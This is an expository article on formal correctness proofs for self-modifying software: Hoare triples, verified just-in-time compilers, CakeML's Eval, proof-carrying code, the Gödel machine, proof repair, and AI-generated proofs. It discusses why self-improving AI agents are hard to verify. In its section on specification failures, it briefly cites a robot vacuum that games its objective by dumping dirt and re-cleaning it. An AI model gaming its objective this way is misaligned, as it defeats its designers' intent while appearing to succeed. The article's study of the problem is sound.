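# Formal Proofs of Correctness for Self-Modifying Software: Their Limits and the Methods That Complement Them

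## What a correctness proof establishes, and what changes when software rewrites itself

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program does what its designers require. Most verification methods assume that the program does not change after it is proved correct. Self-modifying software violates that assumption because it changes its own code, or the parameters that determine its behaviour, while in use. Examples include the compilers in web browsers, which write new machine code for a page that is already open, and AI agents that edit the program they run on.

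Bukatin (2024) argued in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* that formal proofs of correctness are useful where feasible but insufficient in any case, so engineers also need other ways to establish correctness. To judge that claim, we need to know what a proof establishes and which part of that no longer holds after the program changes.

### A small proof

Consider a booking program that keeps the number of free seats on a train in a variable c. Each sale calls a routine, D, that lowers the number by one (the sign := means "takes the value"):

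`if c > 0 then c := c − 1 else do nothing`

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do, such as "the count must never go below zero."

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for claims that a program meets its specification. Authors now usually write it {precondition} program {postcondition}, and it means that if the precondition holds before the program starts, the postcondition holds when the program finishes. For the seat counter the triple is:

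`{c ≥ 0} if c > 0 then c := c − 1 else do nothing {c ≥ 0}`

The condition c ≥ 0 is both the precondition and the postcondition, so it is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Hoare's rule for loops shows that if the routine preserves this condition for one sale, it does so for any number of sales.

A formal proof of the triple is a derivation in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. The assignment rule below is Hoare's. His paper had no rule for conditionals, but *About Hoare Logics for Higher-order Store* (Reus and Streicher, 2005) lists one among the standard rules.

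| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {c − 1 ≥ 0} c := c − 1 {c ≥ 0} | Assignment: replace c by c − 1 in the postcondition |
| 2 | {c ≥ 0 and c > 0} c := c − 1 {c ≥ 0} | Line 1, because c > 0 implies c − 1 ≥ 0 for whole numbers |
| 3 | {c ≥ 0 and not c > 0} do nothing {c ≥ 0} | Doing nothing preserves every condition |
| 4 | {c ≥ 0} D {c ≥ 0} | Conditional: lines 2 and 3 cover both branches |

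Line 4 covers every starting value, which no finite set of test runs could do. Hoare pointed out, however, that a triple doesn't guarantee that the program finishes, only that the result is right if it does. He also made the guarantee conditional on the compiler and hardware behaving as the axioms assume. These assumptions extend to arithmetic, because machines differ in how they handle a number too large to store. One may stop, another may stay at the maximum, and a third may wrap round to zero.

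A proof's trusted base is everything that must work for the proof to apply to the running system. It includes the hardware, the compiler, the proof checker, the loader that puts the program into memory, and the model of the environment. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the seat counter, φ includes the assumption that no other program writes to c.

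### What happens when the routine changes

Now let the booking program keep its decrement routine in memory as data, in a variable d, and call it with the command `run d`. The proof needs one more line to cover the call. The rule that Reus and Streicher give for stored routines requires the precondition to state which code the variable holds:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | {c ≥ 0 and d holds D} run d {c ≥ 0} | Rule for calling stored code, from line 4 |

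(Their condition is slightly weaker than "d holds D". The variable may hold any routine that agrees with D whenever it finishes.)

Suppose the program then overwrites d with a faster routine, `c := c − 1`, which leaves out the test. Line 5 no longer applies, because half of its precondition is now false. Lines 1 to 4 are still theorems and D is still correct, but D no longer runs, so the next sale on a full train sets c to −1.

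Line 5 can lapse even when the new routine is good. If the program had instead written into d a routine that sells seats in pairs, `if c ≥ 2 then c := c − 2 else do nothing`, line 5 would still have lapsed, although this routine also keeps c at or above zero. Each replacement needs a new line 4 for its own code. The pair-selling routine has one, but the routine without the test cannot, because its triple is false when c is 0.

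Hoare wrote that it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that "satisfies the same criterion of correctness". He was thinking of a programmer who revises a program and can redo the proof before anyone runs it again. When software replaces its own routines, the new proof has to be ready while the system is in use, and some procedure has to check it before the change takes effect. A procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change is a gate, and the version that results from an accepted change is the system's successor.

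Proofs about code that rewrites itself are possible. Reus and Streicher gave one for a procedure whose first call adds 1 to a variable y and then overwrites the procedure with a different one, which adds z, then z − 1, and so on down to 1. Starting from y = 0 and z = 3, the first call leaves y at 1 and the second leaves it at 7. Their proof works because an assertion between the two calls specifies which version of the procedure is stored at that point. The proof's writer must therefore know every version of the code in advance, and Reus and Streicher thought it highly unlikely that their language could have a modular logic, one that treats each piece of code separately.

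Later logics place a triple inside the precondition. *Symbolic execution proofs for higher order store programs* (Reus, Charlton and Horsfall, 2023) discusses this approach in presenting a semi-automated verification system. With this approach, line 5 would require only that d hold some routine R for which {c ≥ 0} R {c ≥ 0} is true. The program could then install any routine that comes with its own version of line 4. The proof of the call would still hold after the change because it would depend on the routine's specification, not its text.

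### Four kinds of self-modification

Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, call a program self-modifying if it loads, generates or mutates code at run time. They observe that existing verification methods, including Hoare's, consistently assume that the code in memory never changes. A proof about software that changes must therefore rest on something else that stays fixed, and what that is depends on the kind of change.

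**Code generated at run time.** A just-in-time compiler translates parts of a program into machine code while the program is running, usually for speed. Because the compiler and the meaning of the source program both stay fixed, a proof can aim to show that, for every source program, the generated machine code behaves as the source program specifies. One such theorem covers code that nobody has seen yet. If D were the source program, a correct compiler could omit the test c > 0 only where c is certain to be positive.

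**Live updates.** Some operating-system kernels load and unload modules while they run, and hot patchers overwrite part of a running program, often to close a security hole without a restart. The installing mechanism and the surrounding code stay fixed. The data in memory also stays, and the new code has to take it over in whatever state the old code left it. The new code comes from outside and may deliberately follow a different specification, since people often write a patch because the old behaviour was wrong. A proof about the mechanism alone shows at most that it installs the patch correctly. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026), a student competition entry, noted that there are few ways to prove such programs safe, and offered a full proof for a toy program but only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher.

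**Agents that edit their own source.** Bukatin describes the Self-Taught Optimizer, a 2023 example by Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Stanford. A short program, the scaffold, organises several calls to a language model to get better answers, then uses the same model to improve itself. The language model stays fixed throughout, but it is less useful for a proof than a fixed compiler because no specification exists for what the model will write. The procedure itself did not guarantee an improvement, and the outcome depended on the model. With GPT-3.5 the successive scaffolds got worse, while with GPT-4 they got better by smaller and smaller steps and levelled off after a few rounds.

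**Learning that changes weights.** A neural network that keeps learning in use changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Its program text, including the learning algorithm, stays fixed, so a proof about that text remains valid after every update, but such a proof covers little. Russell and colleagues treat implementing a learning algorithm correctly as the standard part of the problem, and establishing whether the system will learn to satisfy its design criteria as a further, much harder part. Statistical learning theory offers "probably approximately correct" bounds, but mostly for unrealistically simple settings, and even there the bounds require prohibitively many samples to be meaningful.

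The boundary between code and weights can also disappear. Bukatin works on dataflow matrix machines, a type of neural network general enough to serve as a programming language. Changing the weights of such a machine changes its program, and the change can be arbitrarily small.

### A separate research problem

Russell and colleagues listed "the verifiability of systems that modify, extend, or improve themselves" as a research topic distinctive to long-term concerns about AI. Existing tools might not carry over directly, they explained, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from gaining assurance in the obvious way about the accuracy of another system like itself. They left open whether this problem could be overcome and whether other methods of similar strength would share it.

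The topic has since become more practical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and engineers still direct and review the work.

### Bukatin's reasons and his complements

Bukatin gives four reasons why proofs fall short. The first, and to him the most obvious, is that the formalization may fail to capture reality. This can easily happen with the seat counter, c. Many programming languages offer a type of number that cannot be negative, for which 0 − 1 wraps round to the largest value the type can hold. If c has that type, c ≥ 0 is true after any routine, including the faulty one. The proof is then valid, but the specification is useless because it allows a 32-bit counter to show more than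 four billion free seats on a full train.

Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy this requirement by dumping its container and cleaning up the same dirt again. They argue that more proof does not solve this problem, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition against which anyone could verify the requirement.

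The other three reasons on Bukatin's list concern the proving itself. The people or AI systems doing the verification may make avoidable errors. The proof checker may have a bug and accept a false line. The logic itself may also be inconsistent, which would let it prove every statement, true or false. He includes the Löbian obstacle under this last reason. The obstacle is a system's difficulty in proving that a successor with the same logic is trustworthy. He thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, had focused too much on this obstacle, given that nothing can make proofs absolutely reliable in practice.

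His note sketches a research programme and does not estimate how often any of the four failures occurs. Such estimates are hardly necessary to show that proofs are insufficient, since one realistic possibility of failure is enough. They are important for deciding where to focus effort, because a defective checker and a poor specification call for different remedies.

All four reasons also apply to software that never changes, but self-modification adds two problems. The first is repetition. If each accepted change carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that its proof was worthless for any of these reasons, the chance of at least one worthless proof in a thousand changes would be about 63%. (The figures are only an illustration, and real errors are not independent, because a single defect in the checker affects every proof that passes through it.) The second problem, which Bukatin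 himself stresses, is that nobody can write down the invariants of an open-ended system once and keep them. The system and the people around it have to discover and refine them as they go, and at any given time the system may satisfy them only approximately, which a triple such as the one for the seat counter does not allow.

He proposes complementing proof with testing before deployment, correctness checks and other safety measures at run time, and redundancy. He also conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain when changes are gradual. He acknowledges that testing and run-time measures require running the new version, whereas a proof examines source code that is not running. If the new version is more capable than any before it and has bad properties, running it may reveal them too late.

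## Self-modifying programs that have been proved correct

Reus and Streicher's proof covered one small procedure that overwrites itself, but researchers have since proved much larger self-modifying programs correct. One is a compiler that runs inside the program it extends and supports a working theorem prover.

In theory, self-modification is no special obstacle to proof. A fixed interpreter can keep another program's instructions in a table and execute them one at a time. If that program modifies itself, only the table changes, and the table is ordinary data. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) cites a construction that turns self-modifying programs into ones that never modify themselves. However, Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, point out that this abstraction leaves out timing, concurrency and the internal state of the processor, which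 dominate execution in practice. A proof about real machine code has to include whichever of these the program depends on.

### Code as part of memory

Shao and colleagues dropped the assumption that code in memory never changes. They treated code as a data structure like any other and reasoned about it with separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic. Its main symbol, ∗, joins claims about separate parts of memory. P ∗ Q is true if memory splits into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one and Q true of the other. In a simplified form of this notation, a triple for the booking program's call to routine D is:

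`{(c ≥ 0) ∗ (D is at address a)} call a {(c ≥ 0) ∗ (D is at address a)}`

The symbol ∗ ensures that the memory cell for c is not one of the bytes of D, so selling a seat cannot damage the routine. Separation logic also has a frame rule, which lets a proof ignore everything that a piece of code C does not touch:

`if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}`

R can describe another routine, so a proof about one routine remains valid when the program adds or replaces a different one. Reus and Streicher thought this kind of modular reasoning highly unlikely for their own language.

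The logic of Shao and colleagues divides a program into blocks of code that may overlap and that have to be in memory only when their execution starts. They proved the logic sound in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof), and used it to verify several programs, some of which generate code at run time. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), Myreen noted that these examples were small and that none was a complete just-in-time compiler. The logic also did not cover the processor's instruction cache or whether programs finish.

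Later researchers extended this kind of reasoning. Buzzetti worked on programs that overwrite only part of an instruction. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025), the precondition states that memory holds the program, and the proof limits what the program may change. If those limits exclude the program's own addresses, the proof shows that the code stays fixed, so this does not have to be assumed. The case studies come from s2n-bignum, a cryptographic library. According to the paper, the logic also supports self-modifying code, although such libraries may not contain any.

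Automatic analysis takes less human work than these proofs but gives weaker results. For each point in a self-modifying program, an analyser can compute a set of memory states that includes every state the program could reach there. Researchers have proved one such analyser correct in Coq and run it on several of the example programs from Shao and colleagues. It can show that a program is memory-safe, roughly that it reads and writes only the memory it should, but not that it computes the right answer.

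### A processor that may run old code

A processor keeps copies of recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called the instruction cache. When a program overwrites an instruction, the new version goes into main memory, but the processor may still run the old version from the cache.

Myreen built this hazard into a model of x86 processors, the type in most personal computers. The model has a main memory, m, and an instruction cache, i. Data operations use only m, while the processor takes an instruction from i whenever i has a copy. Before each instruction, the cache may drop any entries and load any others from m. The model therefore allows updates that a real cache could not perform, such as loading the whole memory at once, but a proof that covers every update the model allows also covers the ones that real caches perform.

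These updates can only remove outdated entries. An entry becomes outdated when a program writes to an address that the cache already holds.

The instruction `xchg eax,ebx` shows how the logic handles this. It is a single byte, 93 in hexadecimal notation, and it swaps the values of two registers (storage slots inside the processor). Its triple is:

`{eax v ∗ ebx w ∗ pc p}  p : 93  {eax w ∗ ebx v ∗ pc (p + 1)}`

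Here pc is the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. The middle part means that address p holds byte 93 as code. Myreen defines code as data that is safe to execute, which means that the cache has no outdated copy of it. Suppose a program writes 93 to an address p that used to hold a different instruction:

| Event | What a proof can claim about address p |
|---|---|
| The program writes 93 to p | Byte 93 is there as data, but the cache may still hold the old instruction |
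| The program puts p into eax and executes `jmp eax` | Byte 93 is there as code |
| The processor executes the instruction at p | The triple applies, so eax and ebx swap values |

The proof in the middle row depends on an assumption about the hardware. Intel's manual of March 2009 permitted self-modifying code in sequential programs if the program jumped to the new code, or to some intermediate code, before running it. Myreen found this description ambiguous and assumed as little as he could. In his model, only a jump to an address held in a register clears the cache. He and others had already extensively tested the model's treatment of individual instructions against real processors.

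### From bytecode to machine code

Myreen used this logic to verify a just-in-time compiler for a bytecode, an instruction set for an imaginary machine. Its eight instructions work on a stack of numbers. The following program finds the greatest common divisor of the top two numbers by repeated subtraction. The last column shows where each instruction's translation begins, in bytes from the start of the generated code.

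| Position | Bytecode | Effect | Machine code begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | jeq 6 | Go to 6 if the top two numbers are equal | 0 |
| 1 | jlt 4 | Go to 4 if the top number is smaller than the second | 8 |
| 2 | sub | Subtract the second number from the top number | 16 |
| 3 | jump 0 | Go to 0 | 18 |
| 4 | swap | Exchange the top two numbers | 23 |
| 5 | jump 0 | Go to 0 | 25 |
| 6 | stop | Finish | 30 |

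If the stack starts with 6 on top of 4, the program subtracts to get 2 and 4, swaps them to get 4 and 2, and subtracts again to get 2 and 2. The numbers are now equal, so it stops with the answer 2.

The proof connects the imaginary machine to the real one through a coupling invariant, a condition that relates each bytecode state to the machine states that represent it. The condition has several parts:

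- Register eax holds the top number, and register edi holds the address of the rest of the stack.
- The stack has the free space that the bytecode state specifies.
- Memory holds the translation of the whole bytecode program, as code, from some address a onwards.
- The program counter holds the address where the translation of the current instruction begins.

Consider the swap in the example. Before it, eax holds 2, edi points to 4, and the program counter is a + 23. The translation is a two-byte exchange instruction, so afterwards eax holds 4, edi points to 2, and the program counter is a + 25. The translation of instruction 5 begins there, so the invariant still holds. Myreen proved the same for every step that a bytecode program can take from a state s to a state t:

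`if s → t, then {inv(s)} ∅ {inv(t)}`

The middle of this triple is empty (∅) because the invariant already includes the code. By induction, the invariant holds throughout a run of any length. Myreen also proved that the code generator establishes the invariant. Together, these results prove that the compiler will translate and run any bytecode program that reaches its stop instruction, and finish with the correct stack, if the machine has enough memory. Unlike Hoare's original triples, this theorem guarantees that the machine code finishes.

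This version generates all its code before running any of it. Myreen's second version translates code only on demand, and the generated code causes changes to itself. At first, each branch contains a five-byte call to the code generator. When the program reaches that branch, the generator translates the destination if necessary, then overwrites the call with a five-byte direct jump. If the two numbers in the example are equal from the start, the generator does not need to translate the subtraction.

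The invariant for this version allows each jump to take either form, provided that a direct jump leads to a correct translation. Myreen's proof covers every version of the code that the generator can produce, in whatever order the input causes them to appear, whereas Reus and Streicher's had to specify which version was in memory at each point. The added flexibility roughly doubled the compiler-specific proof script, from 1,231 lines to 2,550.

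On real hardware, the first version found the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000 in 0.13 seconds, about as fast as an equivalent C program. For this test, Myreen used a small, unverified C program to obtain executable memory from the operating system and start the compiler.

### A compiler inside the running program

CakeML is a programming language with a much larger verified compiler, built in the proof assistant HOL4. An early version offered an interactive prompt, but later versions translated whole programs before they started. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) added an operation, Eval, that lets a running program compile and execute new source code. The old and new code can call each other's functions and share data.

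Eval complicated the existing proofs. The compiler works in more than 30 passes through eight intermediate languages, and the proof for each pass shows that it preserves the program's meaning. With Eval, a program contains an instruction to execute a block of bytes, which therefore needs a meaning in every intermediate language. Working backwards from the bytes to the source code is impractical, and storing every intermediate version of the new code would be inefficient.

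Sewell and colleagues solved this by adding an oracle to the formal definition of each language. The oracle is a list of all the programs that Eval will receive during a run. The list is well defined because the formal definition is deterministic: with the outside world's responses fixed, the program can make only one sequence of calls to Eval. The meaning of "execute these bytes" then follows in four steps:

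1. Take the next program from the oracle.
2. Compile it with the passes that remain between this language and machine code.
3. Check that the result is identical to the bytes.
4. Give the bytes the meaning of that program.

Each pass translates the programs in its oracle to produce the oracle for the next language, so the two stay in agreement.

The oracle exists only in the proof, so the running program has no list of future inputs and does not carry out these steps. Sewell and colleagues instead proved that the checks would always succeed for CakeML's interactive prompt, which reads source code from a user, compiles it, runs it and waits for more.

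CakeML's ordinary type checker could not prove the prompt safe. It cannot check code that does not exist yet, so it rejects every program that uses Eval. The prompt therefore runs the type checker on each new piece of source code as it arrives and compiles only what passes. Code that passes cannot misuse the language's features, but it may still compute something its author did not intend.

Some of the hardest work was on optimizations that rely on seeing the whole program. One of them looks for global variables that are set in only one place, so that the compiler can treat their values as known. Code added later by Eval might set such a variable again, so Sewell and colleagues had to prove that new code sets only new variables. They also turned off the removal of unused functions in programs with Eval, because later code might need those functions. The project took more than 450 commits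 (recorded sets of changes) to a development of over 320,000 lines.

Eval's main purpose was to support Candle, a verified theorem prover whose users write their own proof procedures while it runs. Loading Candle's standard library takes 4,356 Eval operations and 98 seconds. HOL Light, the established prover on which Candle is based, takes about 75 seconds to load its own version of the library.

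Sewell and colleagues list several things that their proof leaves out:

- **Cache flushing.** After installing new code, the program calls a C function to clear outdated instructions from the cache. CakeML's model of the hardware has no instruction cache, so the proof does not establish that this call is correct.
- **Memory permissions.** The operating system must allow the program both to write to the code area and to execute what is there. The model does not include these permissions, and some operating systems do not allow this combination.
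- **Reading a file.** The compiler inside the program must start from the state in which the original compiler finished. The original compiler cannot build its own final state into its output, so the prompt reads that state from a file. The theorem assumes that the prompt receives exactly the bytes that the original compiler saved.

The proof of Myreen's much smaller compiler covered the cache, so the larger system has a weaker guarantee on this point. All three items are part of Eval's trusted base. Eval initially ran only on Linux with 64-bit x86 processors.

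### Why the proofs work, and why agents are different

Myreen's compilers and CakeML's Eval both depend on three things staying fixed: the code generator, the definition of the source language, and the requirement that the machine code behave as the source program specifies. One proof about the generator therefore covers all the code it will ever write, and the system does not need to prove anything new at run time.

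This pattern can work for sophisticated compilers. Sewell and colleagues describe work by Barrière and others on a verified compiler that optimizes a program based on its behaviour so far, then undoes the optimization if that behaviour changes. The source program stays the same throughout, so the machine code can always be compared with it.

The method has also proved useful in widely used software. In a 2007 grant to Yale University, the National Science Foundation described software that manipulates code at run time as a critical but bug-prone part of many systems. In 2020, Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues, in *Specification and verification in the field*, applied formal methods to Linux kernel compilers that translate small programs, such as network filters, into machine code. They verified a new compiler and found 16 previously unknown bugs in five others already in use. The kernel's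 developers accepted the new compiler and the bug fixes, but most of the kernel remains unverified.

These proofs do not cover an AI agent that may change any part of itself for any purpose. Myreen's on-demand compiler requires its code generator to remain intact in memory, and the theorem about Eval applies only to the exact compiler that the CakeML team verified. An agent could rewrite the part of itself that produces changes, and a proof about the old part would then no longer apply. Even if the agent left that part alone, the part might be a language model, whose output has no specification.

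The agent's changes also lack a source program to match. A just-in-time compiler is supposed to preserve behaviour, whereas an agent often changes its code to behave differently. If an agent wrote its changes in CakeML and installed them with Eval, the theorem would still hold, and the machine code would match the agent's source code. But if the agent wrote a booking routine that omitted the test for free seats, the machine code would omit it too and sell seats on a full train.

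An agent that could change its code only to make it faster would fit part of the pattern. Its old version could serve as the source program, and each new version would have to behave the same way. Because the agent is not a verified generator, every change would still need its own proof that the behavior stayed the same.

Candle lets users add proof procedures of any kind, but only a small kernel of functions can create a value of the type "theorem". The type system prevents other code from bypassing the kernel, so even a badly written procedure cannot produce a false theorem. An agent's designers could protect a similarly narrow property if they could define it precisely and prevent the agent from modifying the code that enforces it. Properties that depend on what the new code does would still need a separate proof for each change.

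## Requiring a proof with every change

When every change needs its own proof, the gate can require whoever proposes the change to supply the proof, and then only check it. A change submitted with its proof is called a proof-carrying update. Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, because the checker follows the given steps instead of searching for them.

### Proof-carrying code

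George Necula and Peter Lee described this arrangement in 1996, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, and named it proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating-system kernel to run programs from untrusted suppliers. Their example was the packet filter, a small program that inspects each data packet arriving from a network and decides whether a particular application should receive it. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty filter there can corrupt the whole machine.

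The procedure has four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, the policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also required all jumps to go forwards, so that every filter finishes.
2. The supplier uses the code and the policy to compute a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The supplier proves the formula and sends the code and the proof together.
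3. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code at full speed. Otherwise, it rejects the code.

The simplest of their filters accepts every packet that uses the Internet Protocol. It needs only the packet's type, which it finds in the eight bytes that start at position 8. If the packet starts at address p and is n bytes long, a simplified version of the policy and the condition is:

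`Policy: n ≥ 64, and a filter may read 8 bytes at p + i if i is a multiple of 8 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n − 8`

`Condition: the filter may read 8 bytes at p + 8`

The proof is that 8 is a multiple of 8 and is no greater than n − 8, which is at least 56.

Because the host recomputes the condition, it will reject code that someone has made unsafe in transit. If an attacker changed position 8 to position 8,000, the new condition would be about p + 8,000, and the enclosed proof would not establish it. If the attacker changed only the type of packet the filter looks for, the condition would stay the same and the host would accept the code. The altered filter would be safe but would deliver the wrong packets, which the policy does not forbid.

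Necula and Lee wrote several filters in assembly language. The host validated each filter's proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than equivalents that used an interpreter or run-time checks. Producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty, but a supplier can use an unreliable source of proofs, such as a language model, because a wrong proof fails the check. Only the policy, the program that computes the condition, the proof checker and the hardware have to be trusted.

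The booking program's gate could use the same method and require each new routine to come with a proof that the routine keeps c at or above zero. Even a routine that never sells a seat would pass.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a system that both supplies and runs its own new code. It runs two programs in the same memory. One deals with the environment and earns rewards. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs that rewriting some part of the machine would increase its future reward. A rewrite may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

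The machine starts with axioms that describe:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- how the environment behaves, as far as the designers know, and how it produces rewards
- the machine's own initial program, including the proof searcher
- the standard rules of logic, arithmetic and probability
- the utility u, which is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life T.

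In symbols, for a machine in state s and an environment Env:

`u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]`

The proof searcher generates programs that construct proofs and runs them in a systematic order, so that no candidate waits for ever. Each candidate can also propose a rewrite. The machine carries out the rewrite only when it has a proof of this statement:

`u(carry out the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and continue searching)`

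Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is based on the right-hand side of the inequality, which is the value of continuing to search. Suppose the machine has found rewrite A but might find a better rewrite, B, an hour later. The value of continuing to search already includes the chance of finding B, so a proof of the inequality shows that installing A now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, although it need not be the best possible program.

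The theorem assumes that the logic is consistent and that the designers can express the utility formally. The guarantee applies to a real machine only if the axioms describe its hardware and environment correctly. The theorem sets no useful limit on how long the first rewrite will take, and the machine makes no improvement whose value it cannot prove.

Necula and Lee's filters needed only a proof of safety, which follows from the code and a few facts about memory. A Gödel machine has to prove that a change is worthwhile, which also requires facts about the world. To replace the seat-selling routine with a faster one, it would have to prove that the extra speed will increase its expected reward more than any other use of the same time would. Few environments have axioms precise enough for such a proof.

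No full implementation of the Gödel machine is known. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published work towards one in 2011 and 2012, including an interpreter that lets a program inspect its own state. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is named after the Gödel machine but uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

### Re-proving less after each change

Checking a complete new proof after each change repeats much of the earlier work. Diana Gordon looked for ways to avoid this in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). Her agents followed plans written as finite-state automata, diagrams in which arrows show the possible transitions between states. The agents altered their plans by evolutionary learning while in use. Each plan had to pass verification before use and after every alteration, and plans that failed were sent for repair.

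Gordon's first way of reducing verification was to prove in advance that certain learning steps preserve certain kinds of property. For example, a step that only removes an arrow takes away some of the agent's possible courses of action and adds none, so if the old plan never allowed the agent to sell a seat on a full train, the new plan doesn't either. The agent can take such a step without further verification, but a step that adds an arrow has no such guarantee.

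For the remaining steps, she wrote algorithms that recheck only the part of the plan each step could have affected. In her experiments, they were much faster than verifying the whole plan again, though the plans were small compared with ordinary software.

Large proofs can also benefit from this kind of division. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a just-in-time compiler with a proof that extends down to its machine code. The proof takes about 485,000 lines of Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, for about 6,500 lines of C. A change to one function mostly requires Lean to recheck only that function's proof, so the developers compiled each code generator as a separate function. This saves checking time, but someone still has to write a new proof if the change breaks the old one. Adding several optimizations also raised the amount of proof per line of C, from about 45 lines in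 the first version to about 75.

A neural network is harder to divide, because one round of training may change every weight. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Shubham Ugare and colleagues use a verifier that splits a hard question about a network into cases until it can settle each one. After an update, their tool reuses the split that worked for the old network, leaving out the divisions that helped least. This was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for a set of small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. At those rates, a verification that used to take a day would still take six to ten hours.

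### Repairing broken proofs

A small change to a program can invalidate a large part of its proof. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009, found this when they added a new way to reply to messages. The change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many properties that the rest of the proof relied on. Redoing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

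Proof repair automatically adapts an old proof to a changed program or specification. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2021), by Talia Ringer and colleagues, covers changes that replace one representation of data with an equivalent one, such as unary numbers with binary ones. Its tool uses the correspondence between the two representations to translate each old proof into a proof about the new one. It cannot do this when a change makes the program behave differently, because there is then no equivalence to use.

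AI models can attempt such cases too, since the proof checker will reject their mistakes. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying the code as programmers continue to optimize it for new processors. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project that develops the Lean language, reports that the proofs adapt to these rewrites. It quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team, who claims that the team verifies code faster than it can write it. The presentation gives no failure rate.

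A proof can also stop working when the prover changes, even if the program stays the same. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes a system for a related task, rewriting proofs that already work. An AI agent writes complete replacements, and a checker tests each one on every required version of the Lean prover.

Moving to a different prover is a much larger job. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents took six weeks to move the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, from the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to Lean. The original core had 149,038 lines, and the new one has 391,963, including comments and blank lines.

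Longer proofs may be harder to maintain. *SeVerus* (2026) compared agents' proofs about Rust programs with reference proofs. Assertions, which state intermediate facts to guide the prover, made up 30% of the lines in the agents' proofs and 24% in the reference proofs. The agents' proofs also tended to contain more duplicated code, and the agents rarely restructured existing code. These habits don't make a proof wrong, and extra assertions can make its steps clearer. But when a program changes, a duplicated argument may need the same repair in several places.

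### The cost of proof in 2026

The largest recent example is AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents from Google DeepMind. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that the agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Signal is a messaging application whose encryption protocol WhatsApp also uses.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents verified a small command-line program, not the application itself. The program was linked with libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol. The agents worked on the version compiled for Arm processors, so the guarantee does not depend on the compiler.

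ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people and AI models wrote the specifications together and that human experts reviewed every one. The agents wrote the proofs in two main parts. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives just over 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million for showing that the machine code implements it. The summary of DeepMind's announcement gives the total only as "over three million". The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely.

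The specifications covered one-to-one sessions, from setting up a connection to exchanging messages. They required that:

- an outsider cannot read or forge messages
- earlier messages stay secret if an attacker later obtains a key
- later messages become secret again after a temporary compromise.

The proofs of these properties covered attackers with ordinary computers. A separate, more abstract proof showed that the connection set-up stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer.

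EconoTimes lists key generation among the omissions. The basic cryptographic functions were also assumed to be correct, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains, so the result does not certify every Signal application, phone or configuration. To test the method, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into copies of the program, and the system proved that each faulty copy violated a security property. The specifications were therefore strict enough to exclude those two bugs, but they may allow others.

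The whole project took four weeks. The table compares it with earlier projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 20 person-years for seL4. Tom's Hardware gives "twenty years" for seL4 and six years for CompCert, and the CompCert figure is probably also in person-years.

| Project | What the proof covers | Lines of proof development | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
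| seL4 | An operating-system kernel | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert | A C compiler | 149,038 (core of version 3.17) | Six years, probably person-years |
| CompCert4Lean | The same compiler core in another prover | 391,963 | Six weeks, with coding agents |
| AlphaProof Code | Selected security properties of a program using libsignal | About 6.5 million | Four weeks, with experts and agents |

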